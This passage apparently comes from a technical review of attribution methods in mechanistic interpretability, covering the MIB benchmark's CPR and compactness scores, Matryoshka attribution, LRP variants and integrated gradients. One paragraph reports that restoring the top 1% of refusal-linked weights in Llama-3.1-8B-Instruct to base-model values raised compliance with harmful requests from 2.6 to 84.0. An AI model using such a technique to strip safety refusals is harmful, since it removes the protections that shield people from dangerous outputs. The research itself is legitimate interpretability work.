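Labels can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and others used the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, it gave ALTI-Logit a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60, compared with 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected the labels. (This measure is 1 if a subject token always ranks first and 1/2 if it always ranks second.)

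Even a correct label shows what should determine the verb, which may not be what the model used. Arras and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only sentences that the model got right, but a model can get the right answer by using a shortcut. An explanation that accurately revealed the shortcut would then get a lower score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method can find the components a model needs for a task. It pairs four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for 12 combinations. In the basic version, the components are the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the input.

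The test keeps the k highest-scoring components and replaces the others with their values from a counterfactual prompt. If d(k) is the resulting difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers, and N is the number of components, then

faithfulness(k) = (d(k) − d(0)) / (d(N) − d(0))

The main score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. It is calculated from ten points on the curve, the last two at 50% and 100%. If a circuit has zero faithfulness until it includes every component, the straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% gives an area of 0.25, which is about what a random ranking scores.

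CPR can exceed 1. If helpful components contribute 6 to the logit difference and a harmful one contributes −2, the full model's difference is 4. Leaving out the harmful component raises it to 6, for a faithfulness of 1.5. A method can therefore raise its CPR by leaving out components that work against the answer, even though this makes the circuit a less accurate copy of the model.

Arora and colleagues add a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. It can't exceed 1 and gives more weight to small circuits. They used both to compare their own method, Matryoshka attribution, with methods from several families. These are averages over the 12 combinations on the validation set:

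| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Learned binary mask | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Activation patching | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| RelP, attention fixed | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Activation patching, the standard that RelP is meant to match, does worse here than AttnLRP or IG with 10 steps. It measures each component with all the others intact, while MIB removes many together. Patching in the opposite direction, which inserts one original value into the counterfactual run, scores 0.28, barely above random. If a task needs several components at once, inserting any one alone may have no effect.

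Arora and colleagues found that the rankings from Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods largely agree on attention heads but not on MLPs. This fits the RelP results, in which plain gradients usually did much better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs. If a ranking puts an essential MLP last, its score falls to about 0.25, however good the rest of the order is, because every smaller circuit fails.

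The unit of attribution can matter as much as the method. When the components are single MLP neurons, the difference in CPR between gradient times input and IG nearly disappears, with averages of 1.49 and 1.47 over eight tasks on Llama. IG still has better compactness, at 0.60 compared with 0.48.

### What Matryoshka attribution learns

Matryoshka attribution trains its ranking on something close to the test itself. But instead of keeping or replacing a component outright, it gives each component with score s a weight

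α = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1, and the method sets c so that the weights sum to k. Each component then outputs α times its own value plus 1 − α times its counterfactual value. Since k changes at random from step to step, a single ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes.

The training objective and CPR both measure the logit difference that remains after replacing low-ranked components, so a high CPR is expected. Without learning, the method scores 1.33, about the same as IG, which its first step resembles. The learning therefore accounts for most of its lead. The method uses 500 backward passes per task, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for IG with 10 steps.

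Learned masks usually need a separate run for each circuit size. Arora and colleagues combined many such runs, which took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution, but the masks' CPR on the test set was still 0.21 lower.

Matryoshka attribution's lead over IG is much smaller on compactness, at only 0.01. When the components are the connections between blocks instead of the blocks themselves, IG is ahead, at about 0.94 compared with 0.83, even though Matryoshka attribution's CPR is four times as high. The method's developers ran these comparisons and tuned the baselines themselves. But they also submitted the connection-level version to MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and it took first place with 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

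Another experiment tested whether the ranking works for whole responses. Arora and colleagues used it to find the weight changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, then restored the top 1% to their values in the base model. The model's score for complying with such requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When they instead chose the 1% with expected gradients, a variant of IG that samples random points on the line, the compliance score was 59.5 and the instruction-following score was 47.5.

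### Do exact totals improve the results?

MIB allows a fairly direct test, because Arora and colleagues ran four variants of LRP that differ mainly in their treatment of attention:

| Treatment of attention | Do the rules conserve relevance? | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | Yes | 0.72 |
| Relevance shared in proportion to attention weights | Yes | 0.56 |
| Ordinary gradient | No | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | No | 1.32 |

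The two variants that conserve relevance do worse than the two that don't. The second row may have a separate problem, since its rule divides by attention scores that can be close to zero, which makes it unstable. But the variant that fixes the weights doesn't have this instability and still does worse than AttnLRP.

Conservation may still be a useful guide to designing rules. The main difference between the last two rows is that AttnLRP halves the gradient at each product in attention, which is meant to prevent double counting. AttnLRP has a CPR of 1.32, compared with 0.85 in the other row, even though it loses relevance at the softmax.

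The third row corresponds to the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used, although Arora and colleagues call it a new variant and use the name RelP only for the first row. On indirect object identification with Qwen2.5-0.5B, these rules score 0.25, no better than random. On the same task, the RelP experiments found correlations with activation patching of between 0.92 and 0.98 for Qwen2-0.5B. The results are compatible because the models and sets of components differ, but they show that a high correlation on single components doesn't guarantee a working circuit.

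A comparison within IG points the same way. The usual version in MIB multiplies a component's total change by the average gradient along the line from baseline to input. In the miniature transformer, the average slope of y with respect to h is 1.22, so the copy of u gets 1.22 and the attention output gets 2 × 1.22 = 2.44. These sum to 3.66 instead of 4. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the component's change at each step, and its scores of 1.22 and 2.78 have the correct sum. Yet in MIB, with five steps, the usual version scores 0.82 and conductance 0.83. (With so few steps, conductance is only approximately complete too.)

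Matryoshka attribution, the highest-scoring method, produces scores that have no meaningful total. With plain gradient descent, they always sum to zero, whatever the model's output. The method's CPR is 2.00 with plain gradient descent, close to the 2.06 it gets with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser.

The verb test gives similar results. AttnLRP beats LRP with fixed attention on four of six models, although only LRP with fixed attention conserves relevance, apart from biases. On BERT-base, the size of the gradient ties with AttnLRP, even though its scores don't sum to a meaningful total. Gradient times input does poorly in all three studies, but the lack of a correct total can't fully explain this, since other methods without one do well.

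### Frozen decompositions against integrated gradients

With attention weights fixed, RelP is close to a frozen path decomposition, so MIB offers one comparison with IG. IG scores 1.30 with 10 steps, against 0.72 for RelP, and still scores slightly higher than RelP with five steps. IG has an advantage because its baseline is the same counterfactual prompt that supplies the replacement values, whereas RelP's frozen slopes come from the original prompt alone.

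The leave-one-out study found the opposite on BERT, where LRP with fixed attention did much better than IG, both at matching the effect of masking single tokens and in deletion tests. But that study scored words instead of components and used different models and tasks, so the two results don't establish which approach is better in general.

Arras and colleagues left IG out of the verb test because its results depend on the baseline, which a user can't tune without labels. They report that earlier evaluations of ALTI-Logit or its two components included IG and favoured ALTI-Logit. The RelP study uses IG only for finding circuits, so it doesn't show how well IG would match activation patching on indirect object identification. Arora and colleagues didn't test ALTI-Logit, DePass, layer-wise target propagation or Unpack.

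None of these three studies compares IG with a frozen decomposition on the same input tokens or tests the scores of complete residual paths. Patching a complete path would require changing a signal along that path while keeping its value on every other path. Testing the scores for components and connections can't replace such a test, because each score combines many paths whose errors may cancel.
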